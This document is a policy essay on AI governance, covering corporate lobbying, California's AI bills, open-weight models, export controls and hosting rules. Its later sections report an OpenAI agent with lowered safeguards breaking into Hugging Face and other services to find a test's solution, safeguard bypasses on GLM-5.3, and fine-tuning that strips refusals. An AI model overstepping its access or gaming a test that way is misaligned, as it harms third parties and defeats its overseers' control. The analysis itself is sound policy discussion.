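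Private rules can also change without notice. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that let one of its products give users worse answers, without telling them, when they seemed to be training competing models. Konwinski objects most to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but users would have had no way to appeal if it had ignored the criticism.

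It is less clear that company rules delay public ones, because legislators can also base laws on them. California's legislators did something close to that in 2025, after a more ambitious bill had failed.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, a public body that would have approved changes to the size thresholds and the auditing rules.

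OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several members of Congress and some academics, including Li. Many opponents feared that it would discourage the release of open models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which Casper and colleagues quote, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

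A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it does not create a board to oversee developers.

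The companies that opposed SB 1047 got a delay, and then a law that required less of them. Lobbying can't be credited with all of this, since Newsom also heard objections from people with no obvious stake in the outcome. But the difference between the two bills is roughly what we would expect if large companies slow institutional change, especially the loss of the board, which would have been a new institution.

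Later events fit the "deny and delay" account less well. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the subject. One of its three leaders was Li, whose company ties Casper and colleagues had criticised. The group's 2025 report recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, and SB 53 contains all of these. The demand for evidence postponed regulation, but it also led, partly through Li's work, to a law that makes companies produce evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want.

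The industry also did not stay united. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the law required relatively little change from them. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Even so, under SB 53 a company that breaks its published promises now risks a fine.

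Companies that lose in one state can also seek help from the federal government. Birhane and colleagues describe an executive order by President Trump as a ban on state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one in court, which could discourage other states from passing similar laws.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money can influence elected officials before anyone spends it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. According to one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target, that decision does not appear in spending records, so the amounts spent are a poor measure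 of this influence.

The sums grew before the November 2026 congressional elections. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had pledged tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The industry was again divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards.

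If most of the candidates the industry opposes win anyway, that would be reasonably good evidence that companies cannot rely on money to keep supporters of regulation out of office. Other legislators might also become less afraid of the industry spending against them.

Such results would be weaker evidence about what voters want from AI policy, because a large national swing can help candidates beat well-funded opponents for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies can also lobby whoever wins. No election result can show whether fear of the industry's money had already held back legislation in the previous Congress.

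### When companies ask for rules

Large companies sometimes call for new institutions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create one, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. Altman may have been sincere both times, since a company can want a federal regulator and still object to a state one. But his testimony would have been more useful to a future agency if OpenAI had also accepted limits closer to becoming law.

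The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might want rules. Some executives may care about public safety. A company may also want to know what the rules will be before it invests, or want to embarrass a competitor whose conduct is unpopular. One expert thought that companies pay for technical advisers in government partly because badly designed regulation hurts business. These motives could help create an institution sooner, and technical advice from industry can make its rules work better.

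When companies help to write rules, the rules may suit those companies. Conversable Economist (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman adapted Stigler's argument. In Peltzman's view, a regulation can do real good and still favour large firms, because they can afford to comply with it. Small drug companies find it harder than established ones to cover the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small American banks closed after the 2010 banking reforms made compliance more expensive.

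It is unclear how far this applies to the most advanced AI models. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that worrying about regulatory barriers made little sense when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps most competitors out. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, so it cannot burden them the way Peltzman had in mind.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most new technology should be left to existing law, because the danger of favouring established companies is so serious. On this view, legislators who write special rules for AI will probably write ones that suit Google and Facebook, while judges can apply the general law on fraud, contracts and negligence to anyone. Delaying special rules would then often be good. Liability law could constrain AI companies, but courts mostly act after someone has been harmed,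 and a person who sues an AI company still has to get evidence from it.

### Supervising a few large firms

A small number of companies can organise against a regulator more easily, as Olson described, but they are also easier for the regulator to watch. An agency with thirty good inspectors could get to know five companies well but would struggle with five thousand. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that because only a few firms build the most advanced systems, the government can keep track of them without a huge increase in its capacity. Other developers are also likely to copy the standards that these firms adopt.

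Ball nevertheless opposes giving the job to one central agency, because the companies could capture it without bribing anyone. AI is so technical that officials would struggle to check what companies told them, and after years of regular contact, officials might come to see problems as the companies do. Ball worries more about other interest groups, however, and notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and a central regulator would give them a single place to press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

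This is a fair warning about Olson's theory, which applies to any well-organised group. An AI agency could slow useful products to protect existing professions while doing little about dangerous products. But legislatures face the same lobbying, and Ball accepts that the problem would arise under any form of regulation.

Ball instead proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and, if it met that body's standards, would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition between the bodies is supposed to keep them efficient and make them harder to capture. It could also lead them to lower their standards to attract developers, so Ball adds safeguards against this. Wei and colleagues heard similar worries that the private auditors who already assess AI companies can be less independent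 because they depend on the industry they check. The government would still need some expertise and independence of its own under Ball's plan, because it would have to notice when a private body had become too lenient and withdraw its licence.

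## Whether open weights reduce the power of large companies

Even if large companies slow down new institutions, publishing model weights helps only if it reduces those companies' power. A company has market power if it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. It has political power if it can get officials to act, or not to act, as it wishes. Open weights directly affect market power, but the argument that large companies delay new institutions is about political power.

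### How publication might disperse power

Suppose a developer charges $10 for text that costs $2 in computing to produce. If nobody else has a comparable model, customers have to pay the $10. If an equally good model has public weights, any firm with suitable chips can offer it, and a host that charges $10 will lose customers to one that charges $5. Competition should push the price down close to $2. Something like this has happened with Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes several open-weight releases from around the Lunar New Year that cost a fraction as much as their American equivalents.

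Open weights also make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. A business that builds its product on a closed model has to accept any changes the supplier makes to the price, the terms or the model, or rebuild the product around a competitor's model. With open weights, it can take the same model to another host or run it on its own machines. Even a business that never moves may get better terms because its supplier knows it could.

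Third, public bodies could run models themselves. A tax office with its own copy would not have to worry about a company withdrawing the model or changing how it behaves. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* makes a similar case for universities, small firms and civil society groups, which would otherwise depend on a few providers. This matters for independence, one of the six needs of a governance institution, because officials may hesitate to confront a company whose product they use every day.

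It is less clear that any of this would reduce corporate delay. Companies with thinner profits have less to spend on lobbying, and by Olson's reasoning an industry with many companies should find it harder to organise than one with few. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, those who have power and fear losing it resist the most. If the model applies to companies at all, cheap open competitors would increase resistance by putting more companies in that position.

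### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying top prices, increase competition among developers, chip makers and cloud providers, and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models are also dangerous, because a few providers become single points of failure.

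They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, using one model's outputs to help train another. For unlawful distillation, they want targeted legal remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. The full list has more than 250 names, including Amazon. Signing did not commit them to publishing a model.

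Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He disagreed about safety, and did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the population could take years.

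Amodei asked for three measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. It should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the economic claims. Amodei's concession about competition is fairly good evidence because his company would be among the losers.

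### Who gains from open models

A company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that people want to run. Artzi (2026) suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if many firms train and run models, perhaps none will grow large enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side, including among academics like himself, whose research depends on open models.

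OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Axios points out that cheap open models could reduce their profits. The first two of Anthropic's measures would also slow its Chinese competitors, including Moonshot. According to The Next Web, the White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. He has held these views for years, and he opposes a ban even though he accepts that it would shield American AI companies from competition. Business models also don't fully explain the companies' positions, because OpenAI has much the same interests as Anthropic but signed the letter.

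Some signatories will probably do well whether open or closed models win. Grogan (2026) reports in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and that its stake was worth about $60.6 billion by February 2026. Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon also hosts open models from other developers, so it can charge for computing either way. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

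Most of the biggest American technology companies asked the government to leave open models alone, which we would not expect if open weights took power away from large companies in general. The most likely explanation is that they expect openness to hurt sellers of closed models and help sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They could be mistaken, and some may have signed the request mainly for publicity, as Artzi suspects.

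Support for open weights is also weak evidence of whether a company will accept public rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's SB 1047 and signed the July letter. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, did not sign. Hundreds of companies, many of them small, united behind the letter's request for fewer restrictions, which casts some doubt on the hope that a more crowded industry would be politically weaker. However, signing a letter is much easier than paying for a long lobbying campaign.

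### What stays concentrated

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make the main objection to the optimistic view in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They divide AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and ask what openness can provide in each. They accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and let people build on existing models. But they find that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI", and that large companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase that concentration.

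In the price example above, competition removes most of the developer's $8 margin, but the other $2 still goes to whoever owns the chips. Open weights also don't give a newcomer the data that a large company collects from its customers, or a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. A company that controls a popular office program can quickly give its users an assistant, whether the model is its own or a free download.

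Free software can lead customers toward a company's paid products. Widder and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI systems. It worked especially well with Google's own chips, which customers could use only by paying for Google's cloud.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats publishing a model as an ordinary business strategy and calls it "strategic market openness". A company gives away something expensive because doing so helps it make money or reach another goal elsewhere. It may publish a small or outdated model to attract people to its paid service. Or it may publish its best model in the hope that the industry will standardise on its designs, which is how Mark Zuckerberg has explained Meta's approach. Foster sorts the resulting relationships between AI companies and their business customers into five types.

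| Arrangement | What the customer gets | What the supplier still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A finished product with AI inside | Nearly everything | John Deere's farm machinery |
| Captive platform | Paid access to a hosted model | The model, data and computing | OpenAI's GPT models |
| Open platform | A choice of models, including competitors' | The computers they run on | Amazon's Bedrock service |
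| Controlled openness | Weights to download, with conditions | Licence terms and technical standards | Meta's Llama |
| Openness | Models and tools under permissive licences | Very little | BLOOM, built by a research collaboration |

Options lower in the table give customers more freedom but require more skill, so small firms and public offices may return to a platform that locks them in, even when a free alternative exists.

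Foster is more hopeful than Widder and colleagues about who else might benefit. Companies are giving away the results of enormous investments, so firms that could never have paid for this work can learn from it. If computing gets cheaper, some of those firms may become real competitors. Something similar happened in manufacturing, where suppliers sometimes came to profit from work that leading firms had outsourced as unprofitable. Foster also expects the motives for openness to last, although he says the framework still needs testing against actual industries.

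Computing power may already matter less to firms that only want to use a model. *Two Loops*, which Luong wrote for a US congressional commission on China, notes that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to work. She worries that Chinese manufacturers then collect industrial data that nobody else has. In that case, openness would make computing less of a bottleneck but data more of one.

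### American companies and Chinese models

The best recent evidence on adoption concerns Chinese models in American businesses. A widely repeated figure is that about 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models, but The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* attributes it only to "some estimates". The figure is too vague to support much, since a startup that tried a model once might count the same as one that runs its whole business on it.

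The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China gave a more detailed account in a joint report published on 20 November 2026. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, and that much of this use is hard to track. Their evidence comes largely from three companies, which they chose as examples and not as a representative sample.

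IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash said it could abandon most of these models almost immediately, though replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

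DoorDash's answer is close to what supporters of openness would predict, because developers have little power over a customer that can drop most of the models it uses almost at once. But both companies still had to pay for computing, and Airbnb runs its models on a service provider's servers in the United States. That fits the objection by Widder and colleagues, since the money has moved from developers to the owners of computers.

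The third company, Anysphere, built the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool on an open-weight base model from Moonshot. This fairly young company used open weights to compete with the large AI developers, as optimists expect. However, Slashdot reported a plan for SpaceX to acquire Cursor for $60 billion. Open weights helped Anysphere grow, but they do not prevent a much larger company from buying it.

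Some evidence also suggests that Chinese openness is a strategy in Foster's sense and could change. The House chairs say that state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version, but it would fall behind if newer ones were released on worse terms.

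Artzi also questions who pays for training. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model also takes a lot of hardware and electricity. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, as the House chairs allege, their open models depend partly on spending by closed American developers. If competition drove those American developers out of business, open models would lose one source of their quality.

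The chairs compare Chinese open-weight models to telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, which took a $5 billion federal programme to remove from American networks. They want the government to support American open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is only partly convincing. Judging by DoorDash's estimate, a model is usually easier to replace than a phone mast, but the chairs are right that a model is harder to find, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

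On this evidence, open weights have shifted some power by giving some customers a stronger bargaining position and putting pressure on companies that sell closed models. But chip makers, cloud providers and the few companies rich enough to train large models remain powerful, and the adoption figures don't show that any company has lost political influence.

### When governments cut off access

Governments, as well as companies, can cut off access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity work. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's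 own foreign employees. Applying a nationality rule to a shared online service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it had seen only minor findings, which other public models could reproduce. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts, but said this order did not meet that standard.

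The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help with standards for later models. Officials had taken a product away from its users within hours and obtained new commitments from its maker in less than three weeks, without a new agency or a public hearing.

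The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, The Next Web reports.

Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term in February. In March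 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed over this. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a separate legal basis for the exclusion, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

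With open weights, the Pentagon would have won the dispute, since it could have run a model without anyone else's consent. Grogan argues that open weights are an instrument of state control because a government that holds them does not depend on a vendor's policies. China's armed forces seem to see the same advantage. IANS describes a military project that called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no connection to the internet.

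Many people would prefer elected governments to decide how armies use AI, and on that view a company should lose its veto. But Anthropic's terms also limited the government, and removing them does not create a public limit in their place. Only Congress, the courts and the department's own rules would then restrain the Pentagon.

### Open weights as insurance

Ball, who proposed the licensed private overseers described earlier, drew a different lesson from the Pentagon dispute. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 Interconnects conversation with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, he said he had long expected governments to fight for control of advanced AI, for both legitimate and illegitimate reasons. He said people would need protection in the meantime and called open weights "the insurance policy."

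Ball's argument is partly about foreign governments, which already fear that an American president might switch off the closed models their public services use. He gave the example of a president angry with Brazil. He thought the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would strengthen that fear and spread it to American companies, because the government can regulate any commercial relationship. The June order, three months later, made the fear about foreign users look well founded.

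But open weights have large gaps as insurance against losing access to a model. A ministry that runs an open model on rented servers still depends on the company that owns them. If that company is an American cloud provider, an order to the provider could cut off the ministry's access. Owning the hardware is safer but can be expensive. Lambert guessed that a very large model might need computers costing $100,000 a day.

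The protection is also weaker if open models fall far behind. Ball expected the leading American companies to pull ahead over the next five years, and thought India, for example, would be unwise to rely on weaker open models. In July, UK AISI found that the gap on hacking tasks was narrowing, which suggests he was too pessimistic about at least the first few months. He was also unsure who would pay for open models in the long run. He suggested sovereign wealth funds and pension funds, but disliked the idea of a single global consortium.

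### Whether an exit strengthens public institutions

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it or complain, and that leaving sometimes makes complaints weaker. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though its customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and so were most likely to press for improvement, had already left.

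Open weights could weaken the pressure to build AI governance institutions. After the June order, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the government reverse it, and Anthropic called for a proper legal process. A company that already ran its own copy of an open model had little reason to join them. If most capable users had such copies, fewer would push for fair rules about when a government may withdraw a model. One episode can't establish this, and some of those who protested may also have had open models available.

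Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. This is probably the best argument that open weights help public institutions. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy an AI assistant and insists that inspectors can see the supplier's records of errors. The supplier has more reason to agree if the ministry could run an open model instead. The ministry would gain some independence, and perhaps some capacity, since its staff would have to learn how to run models for the threat to be believable. But its bargaining power extends only to what it buys. It would need legal authority to make the same supplier open its records on products sold to private hospitals.

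Open weights can also help people avoid restrictions set by public bodies. If a financial regulator required hosted AI services to block certain uses, a bank could download an open-weight model and run it without the block. The regulator would still have some power over the bank, which needs a licence to operate, but much less over an unlicensed lender that did the same.

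## Whether open release leaves regulators with nothing to regulate

A regulator that found the unlicensed lender could at least shut it down. Critics of open release worry more about cases in which the regulator has nobody to send an order to. Their argument has four steps:

1. A governance institution works largely by giving orders, so it needs someone who can carry them out.
2. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.
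3. The people who then hold the weights are numerous, mostly unknown and often abroad.
4. Licensing, monitoring and recall therefore have nobody to apply to.

Few people dispute the second step, but it does not by itself make recall impossible. Car recalls work fairly well even though carmakers no longer hold the cars, because owners register their cars and want brakes that work. But nobody keeps a register of who is running a downloaded model, and an attacker would not want the fix.

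The fourth step is overstated. After publication the developer still has offices and money, and a court could fine it for a careless release, but it can't obey an order to withdraw the model. The third step also groups very different users together. A hospital and a ransomware gang may hold identical files, but health authorities know where to find the hospital. How much a regulator loses therefore depends on which users cause the harm and whether someone else can act in the developer's place.

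### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

The best recent illustration is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in August 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind.

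In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, though they said defenders could benefit too.

If a government had decided in October that both models were too dangerous for general use, it could have stopped Mythos Preview with one letter to Anthropic. After a similar letter, Z.ai might have closed its own service and removed the files from its download page, but every existing copy would have kept working.

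The figures of 64 to 100 percent need careful interpretation. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic can filter requests and close accounts, which Z.ai can't do for a downloaded copy. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more firmly, but a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove such training, as Tse and colleagues accept. Stronger safeguards would have stopped casual misuse and some unskilled attackers, but probably not a determined team.

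Z.ai did take some precautions. Baptista and Chen reported that it held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments, gave selected partners access first, and promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The restriction to verified users probably did little once the weights were out, because anyone with a copy can use the model without being verified by Z.ai.

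*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which came out before Anthropic's report, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, and pointed to Kimi K3's weak results on the most serious kind of attack. That was a reasonable guess in August, but it carries less weight now that both CAISI and Anthropic have tested GLM-5.3 itself and found it strong.

Supporters of openness also make a political argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. On this view, preventing that concentration may be worth regulators losing control of the model.

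### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said the agent had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to test them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and that the models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems to look for the solution.

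The intrusions went beyond Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the cloud company Modal Labs said the agent had entered its systems, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts, each on a different service. OpenAI promised to notify the owners.

In this case, a regulator would easily have known whom to address, because OpenAI was a known company that controlled the models and could stop the test whenever it chose, but the break-in still happened. It also had little to do with OpenAI's policy of keeping weights private, since a developer that planned to publish its model could have run the same test and made the same mistake. The incident does not show that closed models are as hard to govern as open ones.

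Having a company to contact did help afterwards. OpenAI could say which models had been involved, what they had been trying to do and how many other accounts they had entered. If a stranger had caused the same damage with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face could have studied its own logs but would have had no company to ask.

Even so, the public had to rely on OpenAI to explain the break-in voluntarily. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions about it. OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mostly as incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably doesn't cover a break-in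 like this one.

### Rules for developers before release

The developer of an open-weight model is easiest to regulate before it releases the model, while it still holds the only copies. At that stage a regulator can require tests, demand changes or forbid the release, as it could with a closed model. But with an open model, the regulator has to get everything right before release.

Tse and colleagues say testers should examine the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from the weights, as well as the version the developer plans to publish. That requires full access to the model and deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse before deciding to release it.

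A regulator could also require measures that still work after a model's weights are published. The most promising is to remove hazardous material from the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models whose developers added safeguards later, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model dangerous documents. The method also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous and still have a good coding assistant, but finding flaws in software is part of programming well. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a stronger coding agent, and the resulting model was also very good at finding exploits.

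Rules for developers can't correct a mistake once a model has been released. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and advise developers to suspend the release of red models. If a released model turns out to be red, their framework leaves the response to everyone other than the developer.

These rules also apply only within the country that makes them, which is the main problem with a national ban. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The simplest version would forbid American developers to publish weights, which would stop Ai2 but leave every Chinese model online. A wider ban could forbid American companies to host or use foreign open models, and most large companies would probably obey. The most complete version would forbid private individuals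 to possess the files. It would be by far the hardest to enforce, since officials would have to search people's computers, and it might conflict with the US Constitution, because some American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech.

### Chips and export controls

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and few companies make them. A government that controls chip sales can slow a foreign developer that would ignore its other orders. The same controls can limit how many copies of a very large model a buyer runs at once.

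US export controls did not prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model of its day. The Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List in January 2025, which made it hard for Z.ai to buy American technology legally. Z.ai then produced the model entirely on Chinese hardware. The controls may still have made its work slower and more expensive, and they may matter more in future. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip runs models at about 60 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, itself several years old, and cites a projection that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

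Chip controls are also a crude way to regulate models. A chip supplier knows who bought the chips but usually not which model the buyer is running. And running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it did.

In theory, hardware could enforce finer rules. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt a model's weights so that chips would run or modify the model only after an authorised unlocking step. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. The encryption would also give whoever held the keys a veto over use, so a model protected this way would be open in a much weaker sense.

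Publishing a model's weights also makes export controls harder to enforce. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had such a chokepoint, because all access to the models depended on Anthropic. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights when it released the model three days earlier, the order could still have shut down the service, but people around the world would already have had copies.

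One precedent is PGP, a free encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. It soon spread abroad, at a time when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Customs investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years before the government dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. They had found the right person, but he could not have retrieved the program even if a court had convicted him.

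### Hosting platforms

Most people who use a very large open-weight model don't run it themselves. They rely on sites that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, and on cloud companies that run the model for paying customers. Tse and colleagues regard the distribution sites and the businesses that deploy models as the main places where anyone can still check users' identities and watch for abuse.

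A rule for distribution sites can make a dangerous model harder to find. It could require sites to check who is downloading, or to remove versions stripped of their safeguards. But it cannot cover copies that people share directly. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

Companies that run models are a stronger control point. A cloud company that offers GLM-5.3 has much the same controls over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's users. If the law required the company to use those controls, its customers would face limits similar to those on a closed model. There are many more such companies than leading developers, and the worst of them could move to a country with no rules. But an attacker who needs a large model and can't afford the hardware still has to rent it from someone.

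IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. Everyone else may run, modify and sell it freely. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the rest of the licence as close to the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. The review requirement covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already have large security teams, but not smaller hosts, whose security would probably benefit more from a review.

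### Businesses that deploy models

Regulators can apply the same rules to deployers, the businesses and public offices that use a model, whether the model is open or closed. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first. If the model keeps sending people with heart attacks to the back of the queue, the health authority can order the hospital to stop using it, and the hospital can comply. An open model may make enforcement easier, because the hospital can't blame the problem on a change its supplier made overnight.

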